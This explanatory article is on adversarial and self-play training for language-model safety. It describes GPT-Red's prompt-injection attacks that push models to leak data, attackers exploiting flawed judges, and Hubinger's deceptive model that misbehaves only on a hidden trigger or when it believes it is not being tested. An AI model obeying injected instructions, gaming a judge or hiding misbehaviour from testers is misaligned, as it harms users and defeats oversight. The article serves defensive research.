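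Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely. The proof uses a simplified game in which a refusal always scores 0 and an unsafe answer scores less. The defender must average at least 0 at equilibrium, because it could score 0 by refusing everything. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would gain by sending it, so this would not be an equilibrium. However, the judge determines which answers count as safe, and training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

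The researchers tested the trained models with three attack methods that had played no part in training. X-Teaming plans a conversation over several messages, PAIR revises a prompt after seeing the reply, and AutoDAN searches for effective prompts automatically. The table shows how often each succeeded before and after self-play training:

| Defender | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
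| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 88% → 62% | 30% → 15% | 52% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88% → 80% | 31% → 19% | 56% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 76% → 66% | 22% → 11% | 17% → 11% |

Every attack's success rate fell, so the defenders had learned more than how to beat their training partner. X-Teaming still succeeded in most attempts against all three models, probably because the self-play attacker sent only single messages, which gave the defenders no practice with long conversations.

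On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the largest model originally gave harmful answers 74% of the time. Training on a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 51%, and self-play, in which the attacker and defender both adapt, reduced it to 37%. More varied attacks may be part of the reason. When an attacker trained against a frozen defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

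Several projects vary this loop. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also has one model alternate between the roles, and adds replay of earlier experience. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together in stages, using more detailed rewards.

### OpenAI's GPT-Red

OpenAI has run this kind of training on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker mainly for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. The computing power was similar to what OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. One round works as follows:

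1. Choose an ordinary task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.
2. Let the attacker edit one permitted place, for example a single search result. It can try drafts on the defender before submitting one.
3. Check that the attack respects these limits, and give the attacker no reward if it doesn't.
4. Let the defender continue with the task. The attacker earns reward if its goal succeeds, and the defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
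5. Update both models.

The check in step 3 has much the same purpose as the rationality condition in Overcooked. An attacker that could rewrite anything would find failures that no real attacker could cause.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different strengths. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses. Later attackers were better against almost all versions of the defender, old and new, so there was little sign of the cycling that affects self-play in some games.

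OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. The researchers also held out whole datasets and all tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one. In another test, based on a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but fewer than 4% succeeded. None of the human-written attacks from that competition worked.

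These are strong results against unfamiliar attacks, but the test with GPT-Red is not a full adaptive attack. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so it could adjust its drafts to GPT-5.6 but had not learned from many games against it. KataGo's repaired networks also held up well until researchers fine-tuned the attackers against them. A comparable test here would fine-tune an attacker against a frozen GPT-5.6. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers as its models improve.

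### When the judge is wrong

Attackers learn to exploit the judge as well as the defender. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the defender had to avoid symbols and pictograms. An attacker learned to ask for a reply in Chinese, which the program that checked the rule reported as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe ambiguous cases like this as common tricks. The attacker wins even though the defender has done nothing its developers would want to prevent.

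The opposite error, in which the judge accepts a harmful answer, is more dangerous because the attacker earns nothing for finding it and the defender has no reason to change. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) criticises fixed, generic judges for steering attackers away from a defender's real weaknesses. It trains the judge as a third player, using labels decided by a majority of several experts. This lets the judge keep up with new attacks, although it still can't learn about a harm that most of the experts overlook.

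Liu and colleagues checked whether their defenders had learned only to score well with WildGuard. The improvements also appeared on tests with other judges and on benchmarks with predefined labels. One model trained with a different judge also improved according to WildGuard. This is good evidence that the gains are real, but it can't rule out errors that all the judges share. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average ability. That would apply to judges too, since they are also machine-learning systems.

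### Searching for unacceptable behaviour

Some alignment researchers hope to use adversaries to find a different kind of failure, in which a capable model pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Paul Christiano with dividing alignment into the problems of judging a system's actions correctly and preventing catastrophes. An adversary can help prevent catastrophes, but only if somebody can judge the system's actions well enough.

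Christiano proposed training an adversary to find inputs on which a model acts unacceptably, then penalising the model for that behaviour. Evan Hubinger develops the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The standard for acceptable behaviour is deliberately low, so that a model can always meet it without losing much performance. Making an honest mistake or doing nothing useful is acceptable, while deceiving the developers could count as unacceptable.

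The case for an adversary starts from how little ordinary testing reveals about rare failures. Suppose a model behaves acceptably n times in training and then runs m times in use, with the same chance of failure each time. If every value of that chance was equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in use is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million runs without a failure, there is still about a 50% chance of at least one in the next million. An adversary could find failures more efficiently by concentrating on inputs that are likely to cause them.

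But some inputs are impossible to produce during training. Hubinger gives the example of a deceptive model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can recognise the answer by multiplying the factors together, whereas the adversary would have to find them first. Christiano's solution is to relax the adversary's task. It only has to describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing an example. Hubinger then estimates the risk from the worst description α:

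$$\max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha \text{ occurs in use}) \times P(\text{model acts unacceptably} \mid \alpha)$$

If the factors appeared in one input in 10 million and always triggered the behaviour, they would cause about 100 failures in a billion uses.

The second probability is hard to estimate without running the model on a real example. Hubinger would leave the estimate to a stronger overseer, such as a person working with the model's help, who can inspect the model's internal workings. Hubinger concludes that the proposal has little chance without much better tools for understanding neural networks. The proposal also needs a model that is competitive, acceptable and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm that it is acceptable.

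The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also argues that searching for bad inputs may not be enough, because there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Even a perfect search would find only the failures that its scoring method detects.

### What an adversary has to be able to change

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts on the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin during training, and the agent had learned to go right.

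Whether an adversary exposes this depends on what it can change and what its score counts:

| Adversary can move | Score counts | What the adversary can find |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies and obstacles | Coins | Levels in which the agent dies or gets stuck |
| The coin | Reaching the right-hand end | Nothing wrong with the agent's goal |
| The coin | Coins | The agent running past the coin |

In the first row, the agent still collects the coin whenever it reaches the end, so the search finds only ordinary mistakes. In the second row, running past the coin earns the maximum score. The adversary also needs a limit on where it can put the coin, because placing it out of reach would be another form of sabotage.

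Even when the score measures the right thing, an average can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin on the right was hardly better at collecting coins that could be elsewhere than a program that ignored them. The agent collected 59%, and the program, which just kept moving right with random jumps and drops, collected 56%. Without that comparison, the agent's 59% would look like the result of a mediocre coin collector.

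A little more variety in training can solve the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. This repair generalised much better than KataGo's training on rings, but the game is far simpler than Go, and someone first had to realise that the coin's position mattered.

### A weakness or a wrong goal

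KataGo and the CoinRun agent fail in different ways. KataGo plays to win, but it misjudges whether a group of stones will survive. The CoinRun agent may avoid every obstacle and still head for the wrong place, which Hubinger describes as capabilities generalising to a new situation when the objective doesn't.

| | Weakness, as in Go | Wrong goal, as in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The agent pursues the intended goal badly | The agent pursues another goal well |
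| Who has to cause it | Usually an opponent who brings about rare situations | Nobody, if the two goals come apart in ordinary use |
| Effect of more skill | Usually helps, as extra search does for KataGo | May make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal |

Recording what an agent achieves when it fails can show whether it lacked the ability to succeed or pursued the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates levels in which the agent dies or gets stuck from those in which it misses the coin but reaches the end. A score that counts only missed coins would not distinguish these failures.

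Prompt injection falls between the two. A model that follows hidden instructions has misjudged whose instructions to trust, which is a weakness. But it may then carry them out competently, so the result can be as harmful as if the model had a wrong goal.

When a model has a wrong goal, an adversary's failure to find a flaw can also be weaker evidence that there is none. KataGo does not hide its trouble with rings, so an attacker can provoke the same mistake repeatedly. The deceptive model in Hubinger's example would look for differences between training and real use and misbehave only when it expected to be in real use. An adversary could search for a long time and find nothing, because the model recognised the search as a test.
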